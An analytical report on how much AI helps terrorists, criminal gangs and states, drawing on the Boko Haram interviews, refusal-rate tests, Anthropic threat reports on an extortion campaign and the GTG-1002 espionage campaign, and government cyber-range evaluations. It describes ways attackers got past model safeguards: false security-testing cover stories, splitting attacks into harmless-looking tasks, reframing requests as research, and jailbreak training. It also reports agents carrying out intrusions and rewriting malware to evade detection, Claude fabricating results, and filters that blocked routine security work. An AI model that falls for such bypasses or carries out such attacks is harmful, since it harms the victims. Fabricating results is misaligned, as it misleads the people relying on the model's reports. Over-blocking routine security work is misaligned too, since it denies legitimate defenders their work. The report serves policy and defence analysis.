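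This limits how much AI can add to the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material, and a 20% chance of building a working bomb if it does. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. An AI model that made the engineering certain to succeed would raise this only to 1 in 1,000. Better guarding that halved the chance of theft would halve the risk, however much the group knew.

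Radioactive sources are easier to find, because hospitals and industry use them. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died, and the authorities screened more than 100,000 people for contamination. A deliberate attack would probably do more damage through fear and cleanup costs than through deaths. AI might help a group identify a badly guarded source or deceive a supplier, but the group would still have to get past locks, licensing rules and radiation detectors.

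### The sceptics' argument

In May 2026, the journal CTC Sentinel published an argument that fears about terrorists and generative AI are often overstated. Terrorists tend to choose tools that are cheap, reliable, and easy to get and adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a Swiss parking timer in its bombs. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but conservative about weapons. On this view, AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but there is little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities.

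The sceptics also point to earlier false alarms. American leaders warned in 2009 that al-Qaeda might attack through computer networks, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* largely supports the sceptics' view. It predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial and open-source tools and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

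This record is good evidence of what terrorists could do before they had capable AI models, but weaker evidence of what they will do in the future. Terrorists may prefer simple weapons partly because complicated ones keep failing. If AI made a complicated weapon much easier to build, that preference would no longer be a reason to expect terrorists to avoid it.

In *Guardrails Under Test*, a reply in the same journal, Adam Hadley, director of the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but applies it to open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. These models are cheap, adaptable and hard to detect, and no provider can close a user's account. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to adopt them, but a biological weapon may remain hard to build even with a model that is easy to use.

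### Boko Haram

The best evidence that a terrorist organisation has adopted AI comes from Nigeria. Boko Haram is a jihadist insurgency that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009 and later split into rival factions, including the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, including senior commanders and technical operators. She had studied the group for almost a decade, and said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk took a lot of trust-building.

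In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published in December, Juelich (2026) describes what they told her in summer 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had used the main commercial models since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, develop new tactics, study failed attacks and improve its security. After a failed assault on a military base, for instance, fighters asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across defensive trenches. Mechanics then modified the motorcycles and the fighters practised the jump before attacking again, according to Legit.ng's *Boko Haram Fighters Reportedly Uses AI Tools for Attacks and Other Operations* (2026).

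iAfrica's *Islamic State Provided ISWAP With Satellite Links and Jailbreaking Training* describes organised cells of five to 20 trusted people who questioned the models and summarised the answers for commanders. Islamic State's central organisation supplied equipment, satellite connections, paid subscriptions and training in bypassing safeguards. A lone attacker would have to do all of this without help.

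The interviews are strong evidence that Boko Haram uses AI, but much weaker evidence of how much AI helps the group. A former member may sincerely believe that a chatbot made the bombs bigger, but practice or better materials could have had the same effect. Interviews also can't establish how the group would have done with only a search engine and instructional videos. Juelich acknowledges limits to the research, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that their policies or models prohibit such help and that they keep improving their safeguards, but their replies don't establish how much help the group received.

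AI is also unlikely to be the main reason Boko Haram is so dangerous. Thurston, in *Boko Haram Is Boring and Deadly*, attributes the group's persistence mostly to manpower and the weakness of the Nigerian state, and draws attention to everyday equipment such as motorbikes, light arms and captured munitions. Boko Haram's members asked the chatbots about this same equipment.

The study found that Boko Haram used AI to get more out of simple weapons, as the sceptics would predict, but adopted it much earlier and more systematically than most analysts had thought. Juelich agrees that the known cases haven't reached the mass-casualty level that AI companies warn about, but argues that small gains can add up to new abilities. She says former members credited AI with an important role in learning to weaponise drones. She also found an openness to mass-casualty weapons, so the group may already want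 them, though nothing in the interviews indicates that AI has enabled it to make one.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, planners assume that something has gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Harvard's Belfer Center published it that October. Juelich is one of its co-authors, so it isn't fully independent of the Boko Haram study.

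In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Stephen Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that reaches the threshold in AI laws such as California's. That threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition doesn't specify how much AI must have contributed, so analysts could still disagree about whether an attack was "AI-enabled" if the attackers had only used a chatbot to translate a manual.

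Casper expects the first such event to involve an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks the developer of a closed model can make it very secure against consistent misuse by training it to refuse, screening requests and answers, and watching for suspicious users. Open-weight models are much harder to protect, and he says about 15,000 models with their refusals trained away are already online.

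The first part of his reasoning depends on how many companies use the full set of safeguards. GAO investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested. Those tests covered bombings and power grids, so the result may not apply to biology, where companies have concentrated their defences. Still, some very popular products could count as "poorly safeguarded".

Casper says that "something's eventually going to happen" and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He is most confident about cyberattacks. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about six months, so he suggests that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that in July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, completed an average of 17 steps of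 a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, released the weights four days later. Casper is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research and no major incident to learn from.

The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. Publishing them in advance is useful because investigators will be able to check them and the authors can't adjust their account afterwards. But the predictions can be tested only if an attack happens, so they can't settle the dispute with the sceptics about whether one is likely.

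### What a single question can test

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports how readily 27 models helped when given almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up.

The models refused fully in 57% of cases. About a third of all responses gave help that the testers judged usable and beyond what a web search would easily find. In 15% of responses, the model first refused and then supplied the content. Two open models with their safety training removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Changing only the stated purpose of a request, from harm to research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

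Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and the average counts every model equally regardless of how many people used it, so it doesn't measure what an ordinary user would get from a popular chatbot. But the two stripped models account for only a small part of the result. If every model received the same number of prompts, more than a quarter of responses would still give usable help with those two excluded.

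A single-question test is a good way to compare models and find gaps in their refusals. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, since a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking. That is reasonable for the chance of getting an answer, but not for the danger, because the test doesn't show whether a person could carry out the instructions or whether an attack would succeed. The organisation's tracker of more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, has a similar limit because an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed the same number of people without it.

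### Conventional weapons or CBRN?

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. Brobst argues that AI companies have concentrated on CBRN weapons and neglected the guns and bombs that terrorists use to kill thousands of people every year. Many attacks fail because of poor planning and technical incompetence, and AI could help attackers overcome both. He compares the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics.

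That comparison probably overstates what a chatbot could add, since the Paris attackers also had combat experience and a network that supplied weapons and hiding places. But Brobst's argument doesn't depend on an increase that large. If terrorists carry out many conventional attacks, making each one even slightly deadlier could cause many more deaths overall.

The companies do give some attention to ordinary terrorism. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that OpenAI lists extremism among the content it disallows and that Anthropic has used it as a testing scenario. Neither company's model reports define extremism.

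The main reply to Brobst is that a biological attack could kill far more people than a conventional one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that a single biological attack could spread around the world before anyone mounted an effective defence, whereas a bomb kills only the people near it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI makes it 5% deadlier, adding 400 deaths a year. If AI also raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by 1 in 10,000, it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the increase is only 1 in 100,000, it adds 100, which is fewer than the 400 added by conventional attacks.

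Nobody can measure the second number well enough to tell which case is real. But the reply based on severity applies only to weapons that spread from person to person, which sarin and radioactive material do not. Brobst also notes that bombings have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack. Contagious pathogens therefore deserve special priority, but it is harder to see why help with a crude chemical weapon should always rank above help with a large bomb.

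Safeguards against conventional misuse also interfere more with ordinary users. Brobst wants stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts, but soldiers, historians and mechanics have legitimate reasons to ask for both. He also proposes that companies work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts. This would interfere less with those users if investigators looked for patterns of behaviour rather than single questions, but it would not affect a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

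## What do criminal groups gain from AI?

AI lowers the cost of crimes that criminal groups already commit, especially fraud and extortion. It gives them no new reason to kill large numbers of people, since nobody would pay them for it. Skilled criminals seem to have gained more than beginners so far, but much of the evidence concerns models less capable than current ones.

### The criminal's calculation

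A group that wants to stay in business has to weigh an attack's likely return against its cost and the risk of arrest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attack by the five hospital extortionists costs $40,000 in labour and tools and has a 10% chance of producing a $600,000 ransom, for an expected income of $60,000. Each attack also carries a 1% chance of arrest. The gang would give up $1 million to stay out of prison, so this risk is equivalent to a $10,000 cost. That leaves an expected gain of $10,000 per attack, or $100,000 a year from ten attacks.

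Now suppose an AI model halves the cost and time of each attack. The gang makes an average profit of $30,000 per attack and can carry out 20 attacks a year, for a total of $600,000. Successful attacks only double, from one a year to two, but profit rises sixfold. Smaller victims also become profitable. Attacking an organisation that could pay only $450,000 would previously have lost the gang $5,000 on average, and now earns it $15,000.

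Killing patients would add nothing to the ransom. If the deaths raised the chance of arrest to 20%, that risk would cost the gang $200,000 per attack, more than three times the expected income. A gang could threaten mass killing to extort a government, but it would have to prove that the threat was real and then collect the money while intelligence services hunted its members. Fraud is far safer because each victim loses a modest sum, many never report it, and the criminal often lives in another country.

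The risk of arrest varies a lot between gangs. Some work from countries whose police leave them alone as long as they attack only foreigners, and those gangs can be more reckless about attacking hospitals.

### How severe harm can still follow

Criminals who only want money can still cause severe harm through carelessness or indifference. In May 2021, a group called DarkSide attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations across the southeast ran dry. DarkSide said it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

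In 2024, another gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine. The attack disrupted prescriptions and payments across the country and cost the parent company about $3 billion, three times the damage figure in the new state AI laws, though lawyers could dispute how much of it counts as property damage. Neither gang is known to have relied on AI.

Malware can also spread beyond its target. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, locked computers around the world in 2017 and led English hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments. Its operators collected only about $140,000 in ransom. Self-spreading malware is a poor way for a gang to make money, because the gang can't pick victims who are able to pay and can't negotiate with thousands of victims at once.

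A careless beginner may therefore be more worrying here than a professional. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives the hypothetical example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself.

Many moderate attacks can also add up to severe losses. If AI led to 2,000 more attacks a year that each cost victims $1 million, the added losses would be $2 billion a year. None would count as catastrophic under the state laws, which are based on the damage from a single incident. The FBI received reports of more than $16 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, most of it from fraud, so even a small percentage increase would be expensive.

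### Two kinds of gain

AI could let unskilled people carry out attacks, or let skilled criminals attack more targets at lower cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 skilled gangs each make ten attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, for 100 successful attacks. If AI doubles their attempts, it adds 100 more successful attacks. If AI instead brings in 1,000 beginners who each make five attempts and succeed 1% of the time, it adds 50.

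The two gains call for different safeguards. A model that refuses to write malware may stop a beginner who asks for it outright. But a skilled criminal can divide the work into ordinary programming tasks, most of which look harmless, so the AI company has to watch for patterns across many requests.

Beginners could already buy much of what they lack, so they may not gain the most from AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime has become a service industry since the 2000s. Some groups sell access to hacked networks, others rent out infected computers, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill run parts of the operation. Where a cheap ready-made tool does the same job, an AI model adds little risk.

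Many criminal businesses struggle more with dull work than with hacking. They have to deal with customers, run servers and launder stolen money. AI that helps ordinary companies with administration could also help criminal ones.

Hughes and colleagues describe two extreme outcomes. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", developers sell a semi-autonomous "crime gang in a box" that one person can operate. The new gangs would still compete for the same infected machines, servers and customers, which would limit their growth. In "vibercrime", AI coding assistants save skilled criminals some time and allow more beginners to enter the market, but its structure stays the same.

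### The extortion case of August 2025

The best-known criminal case shows how much of an attack one person can hand over to an AI agent. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used the programming agent Claude Code in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

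The agent searched thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped the criminal break in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen files. It then analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a system to detect similar activity.

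The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware does. Backups don't help against that threat. But if the victim is a hospital, its computers keep working, so this kind of extortion is less likely than ransomware to delay treatment.

The criminal's level of skill is less clear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the campaign to someone "with limited technical skills". But Anthropic reports that the criminal gave the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. A complete beginner would probably not have had preferred methods.

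The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets one operator do the work of a team. That is a large benefit to a criminal, because needing fewer partners means having fewer people to pay and fewer who might talk to the police. But Anthropic's account gives only the amounts demanded, not the amounts paid, so the campaign may have earned far less than it demanded.

A clearer example of a beginner gaining new abilities is the criminal "with only basic coding skills" in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), who sold AI-generated ransomware. People who buy such ransomware can also benefit from AI without ever using a model themselves.

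### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but chose these because it knew enough about their methods. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched it to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

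| What Anthropic counted | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Used AI to write malware | 67.3% (560) |
| Used AI to hide or disguise files and code | 64.7% |
| Used AI to spread through a network after breaking in | 6.5% (54) |
| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks, and few used it for the step where the hospital gang is most likely to fail. Anthropic sees a shift towards work inside victims' networks. For instance, searches for valid user accounts in a hacked system rose by 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But the shift was small, and Guru and colleagues report that the most common techniques changed little and that the typical account used 16 techniques in both periods.

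The rise in risk is more striking, but it depends on Anthropic's own scoring system. The score adds up points for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score well above zero without an identified victim. This is useful for catching attackers early, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

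Anthropic found that its least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and its most skilled about 20. It concluded that AI now performs technical work for people who couldn't do it before. That is plausible, but the number of techniques is a poor measure of success, because a beginner can ask for help with 16 and fail at all of them.

Like any company's detections, Anthropic's are a partial sample, covering only the misuse it notices on its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid this monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable ones do. The sample could also overstate how much a typical criminal uses AI, because heavy users leave more evidence for investigators to find.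 It also isn't limited to criminals, since at least one account belonged to a state-sponsored espionage operation.

### Evidence from criminal forums

Researchers who read what criminals write to each other have found much less change. Hughes and colleagues searched a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for discussions that mentioned AI-related terms between November 2022 and December 2025. They found 97,895, sorted them by topic with software, and read about 3,200 closely.

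The researchers found that many people were curious about AI, but it had caused little disruption. Beginners got more use from ready-made attack scripts than from AI coding tools. People who could already program saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary software tasks and often in their legitimate jobs. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to find a new vulnerability. AI made the most difference in areas that criminals had already automated, such as manipulating search results, running fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

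"Dark AI" products, which sellers advertise as chatbots for criminals, also disappointed their users. The apparent developers of one, complaining about its press coverage, called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". By late 2024, users were frustrated with mainstream chatbots too, because ways around the safeguards usually stopped working within days or a week. A criminal business needs access that lasts, unlike the GAO investigators, who needed to succeed only once when they got four chatbots to help plan attacks.

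*How Hackers Are Thinking About AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises a smaller study of more than 160 forum conversations, which also found growing interest in AI alongside doubts about how well it works and how it will affect criminals' business models.

The study may miss successful criminals who keep their methods to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers would have every reason to advertise real gains, and that forum users do discuss AI's success in areas such as fake accounts. This is a good argument about people who sell tools, but a weaker one about a gang that uses its own. The study also leaves out serious organised crime groups and states, so it provides little evidence about the gangs most able to shut down a hospital.

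Another concern is that most of the discussions predate the strongest hacking models. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 discussions, but still concluded that AI had not transformed the market. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who used AI to steal data on a large scale, though Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse.

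The evidence from the forums is compatible with Anthropic's cases if a capable minority of criminals has gained a lot from AI and most others have gained little. The market as a whole would then have changed only modestly, but a few capable gangs can do a lot of damage.

### A simulated network attack

Forum posts lag behind the newest models, so tests give a better idea of what criminals may be able to do next. The UK government's AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

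The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

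Ten attempts are too few to prove that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack. But it was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. That simulation involves industrial control equipment, which makes it more relevant to pipelines and power stations.

A practice network of this kind, called a range, lacks many of the defences that protect a real company. The AI model starts with access to the network, so it skips the first step of the hospital attack. Nobody watches for intruders, the network has no defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

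As a hypothetical example, if each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of triggering an alarm that ended the attack, the chance of completing them all unnoticed would be about 19%. A model that finishes 60% of the time on the undefended network would then finish only about 12% of the time. The lower rate would be much better for a hospital, but a gang that can make 100 cheap attempts would still expect about 12 successes.

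Criminals can't simply sign up for a version of the strongest model without safeguards, but they can get weaker models without them. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on what appears to be the same attack.

### Attack against defence

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models that enable highly sophisticated cyberattacks could emerge within months. The alliance named governments, businesses and critical infrastructure as possible targets, Anadolu Agency reported. The warning is consistent with the forum research, because it concerns what future models might make possible, while the forum research covers what criminals have done so far. The agencies may also have secret evidence that outsiders can't check.

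Sceptics cited by Epoch AI reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because criminals need time to build a business around a new tool and safeguards may have kept many of them from using the model fully.

A stronger counter-argument is that defenders gain too. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone. Defenders also have legal access to their own code and can get the best models early. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest hacking models before the public, and in June 2026 it announced it was adding about 150 more organisations. The AI Security Institute says defenders have already reported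 significant advances in finding vulnerabilities.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect a hospital until someone installs the fix, and hospitals often run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find and use flaws faster, but it could have other causes.

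Safeguards against criminals can also hinder defenders. In Mishcon de Reya's own tests, the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model blocked routine security work. AI companies can reduce this problem by verifying security professionals and giving them wider access, as Anthropic does, but a small hospital may have no security professional on staff to verify.

Defenders can make crime unprofitable without stopping every attack. In the earlier example, AI had cut the gang's cost per attack to $20,000. If better defences then halved its chance of success to 5%, its expected income would fall to $30,000, which would only just cover the cost of the attack and the risk of arrest. The AI Security Institute recommends ordinary measures that could help, such as installing security updates promptly, strictly controlling who can access what, and keeping thorough logs. Hospitals that can't afford these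 measures would become relatively more attractive targets.

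## What do states gain from AI?

AI probably helps states work faster and at larger scale more than it gives them new abilities, because state weapons programmes already employ experts and can wait years for results. Even a small gain could matter, though, because states can do the most harm.

States are the hardest actors to model because so little of the evidence is public. Researchers can pay students to attempt laboratory tasks and give half of them a chatbot, but they can't run that experiment on a secret weapons programme.

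### Three kinds of state

States differ in what holds them back, so they also differ in what AI could add.

| Kind of state | What it already has | What probably limits it | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading cyber power | Expert hackers, laboratories, sometimes its own advanced AI models | Staff time and fear of retaliation | More operations at once |
| State with moderate resources | Some specialists, but few in rare fields | Gaps in expertise | A partial substitute for missing specialists |
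| State seeking a weapon it lacks | Money, determination and an unfinished programme | Materials, engineering and the need for secrecy | Faster engineering and better-hidden purchases |

The same country can belong in different rows for different weapons. North Korea, for instance, has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers but no leading AI company.

A moderately resourced state can get a lot of work from one person using an AI model. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local AI models, so closing the subscriber's account stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance.

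Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One of the group's goals was a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the context makes clear that this was the Houthi militia, which governs much of northern Yemen but isn't a recognised state. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

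Faster work also makes a secret programme easier to hide. If the chance of exposure is 10% each year (an invented figure), a ten-year programme has a 35% chance of staying hidden until it finishes. If AI shortens the work to six years, that chance rises to 53%, even if the scientists become no more skilled.

AI could also help states buy goods. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese and Hong Kong intermediaries for European-made goods, and to write enquiries that hid the goods' intended users. Each request looked like ordinary office work. But AI can't supply the uranium or plutonium for a nuclear weapon.

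### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of a state using AI for hacking is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

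The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to many instances of Claude Code. These instances studied networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. The operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to break in and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and use a flaw, and a person reviewed its work for two to ten minutes.

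Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group succeeded against about 10–17% of its targets. That could still be a good result for a spy agency, because one ministry's files may justify 25 failed attempts. Claude also fabricated some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check every result it reported.

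Critics objected that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that security companies usually release, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files. Defenders use these to look for the same attacker in their own networks, and other researchers use them to check who was responsible. The report also doesn't give evidence for blaming China. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic, which was admitting an awkward failure but also sells Claude as a tool for cyber defence.

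Even if the 80–90% figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift. Ordinary scanning software also automates most of a scan, and GTG-1002 relied mainly on existing open-source tools. To estimate uplift, an analyst would need to know how many of the 30 organisations the group could have entered without Claude, and how many people it would have needed. The case is good evidence that a model can carry out most steps of a real operation, but weak evidence of how much a capable state gains from using one.

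The evidence for a later Russian campaign is better. In its September report, Anthropic published technical traces of a group it calls GTG-20006, whose methods match those of a known espionage group, Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described one of these methods, an attack through hotel WiFi. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones.

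GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Normally, when defenders learn to recognise a tool, someone has to build a new one. Automation makes that much less work, which is useful even to a state with excellent programmers.

Anthropic concludes that intent now distinguishes states from criminals more than sophistication does. That is plausible for many break-ins but probably too strong as a general rule, because a state can also recruit an insider, intercept communications, protect its hackers from arrest and coordinate an attack with its armed forces.

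### Positions gained before a conflict

A state may break into a power company's network and hold that access for years without using it. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, partly because the targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. China denies involvement.

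The attack chain for this scenario has four steps: get into the network, stay there unnoticed, learn how the equipment works, and disrupt it when ordered. A leading cyber power already knows how to break in, so its bottleneck is probably keeping access to many networks for years.

If a state had access to 200 networks and lost 30% of them each year as defenders discovered its intrusions, it would have about 69 left after three years. If AI agents kept changing the malware and reduced the yearly loss to 10%, it would have about 146. The state could therefore disrupt about twice as many organisations at once without getting better at breaking in.

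GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were both espionage campaigns, but some of their methods would also suit this scenario. GTG-1002 appears to have passed lasting access to other teams after collecting what it wanted. Another group of Chinese-speaking hackers used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one automated search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic also describes an actor linked to Iran that tracked American warships and catalogued known flaws in shipboard communications and industrial control products. The actor used public sources for this research, and Anthropic doesn't report that it broke into a ship.

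Testing whether a model can enter a network quickly is a poor measure of this danger, because the difficult part is avoiding active defenders for years. The AI Security Institute's simulated attack on industrial equipment is a closer match, but it had no such defenders. A better test would run for weeks, with people trying to find and remove the model.

Intent is also hard to establish, because a spy and a saboteur may need the same access. A government that finds an intruder in its water system can't always tell whether the intruder wants information or the ability to cut off the water. The harm depends on whether a war or crisis occurs, and nobody can predict that from a model's test scores or the state's skill.

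### Five biological research cases

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of scientists who used Claude for research that could contribute to biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

| Subject | Institution or programme | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity | State-sponsored work planned at a military research institute | A safety filter blocked the grant application, but Claude later edited other material from the project |
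| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A credible institution | Weaker Claude models helped plan studies and analyse data |
| How poxviruses disable the immune system | A state-associated laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms, with medical aims | A state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of venoms and a design system |
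| Redesigning toxins | A national research programme | Helped with several projects and with progress reports |

The scientists who wanted to work on chikungunya were among dozens of life scientists who got covert access to American AI models through one platform. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but this only delayed the users, because the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set it up to use more permissive models for biology questions that Claude might refuse.

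The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models provided mostly clerical help and much less uplift than a stronger model would have. In the venom and toxin cases, the filters let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

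Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't claim that the five cases show an imminent biological threat, but Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes them all as uses of Claude to develop biological weapons.

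In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomes the report. He thinks public debate has relied too much on hypothetical cases and that it is now clear some people will try to misuse AI. The report supports that conclusion for hacking and conventional weapons, but its biology cases are weaker evidence because nobody has established what the scientists intended.

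### Why defence looks like offence

To develop a vaccine against an altered virus, a government may first want to know which alterations would make the virus more dangerous, but it may run the same experiments to develop a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention reflects this problem by allowing work with dangerous organisms for protective or peaceful purposes. A programme's purpose becomes clearer when it starts to produce large quantities of an organism or test ways of spreading it, but an AI company may only ever see the planning and the data analysis.

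Scientists in a state weapons programme may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned the truth only after they were promoted. If a similar programme existed today, one of its scientists could honestly tell Claude that the work was for a vaccine.

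But this history can also make analysts too suspicious. Anthropic argues that sophisticated actors hide their intent so that their requests look beneficial. A genuine vaccine researcher's requests would look beneficial too. If analysts treat both an open threat and the absence of one as warning signs, they can't clear anyone on the basis of ordinary requests.

Other signs are also ambiguous:

- Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to get around its restrictions to use Claude for any purpose, so doing so is weak evidence of a weapons programme.
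- Military laboratories do defensive work, as the US Army's infectious disease laboratory does.
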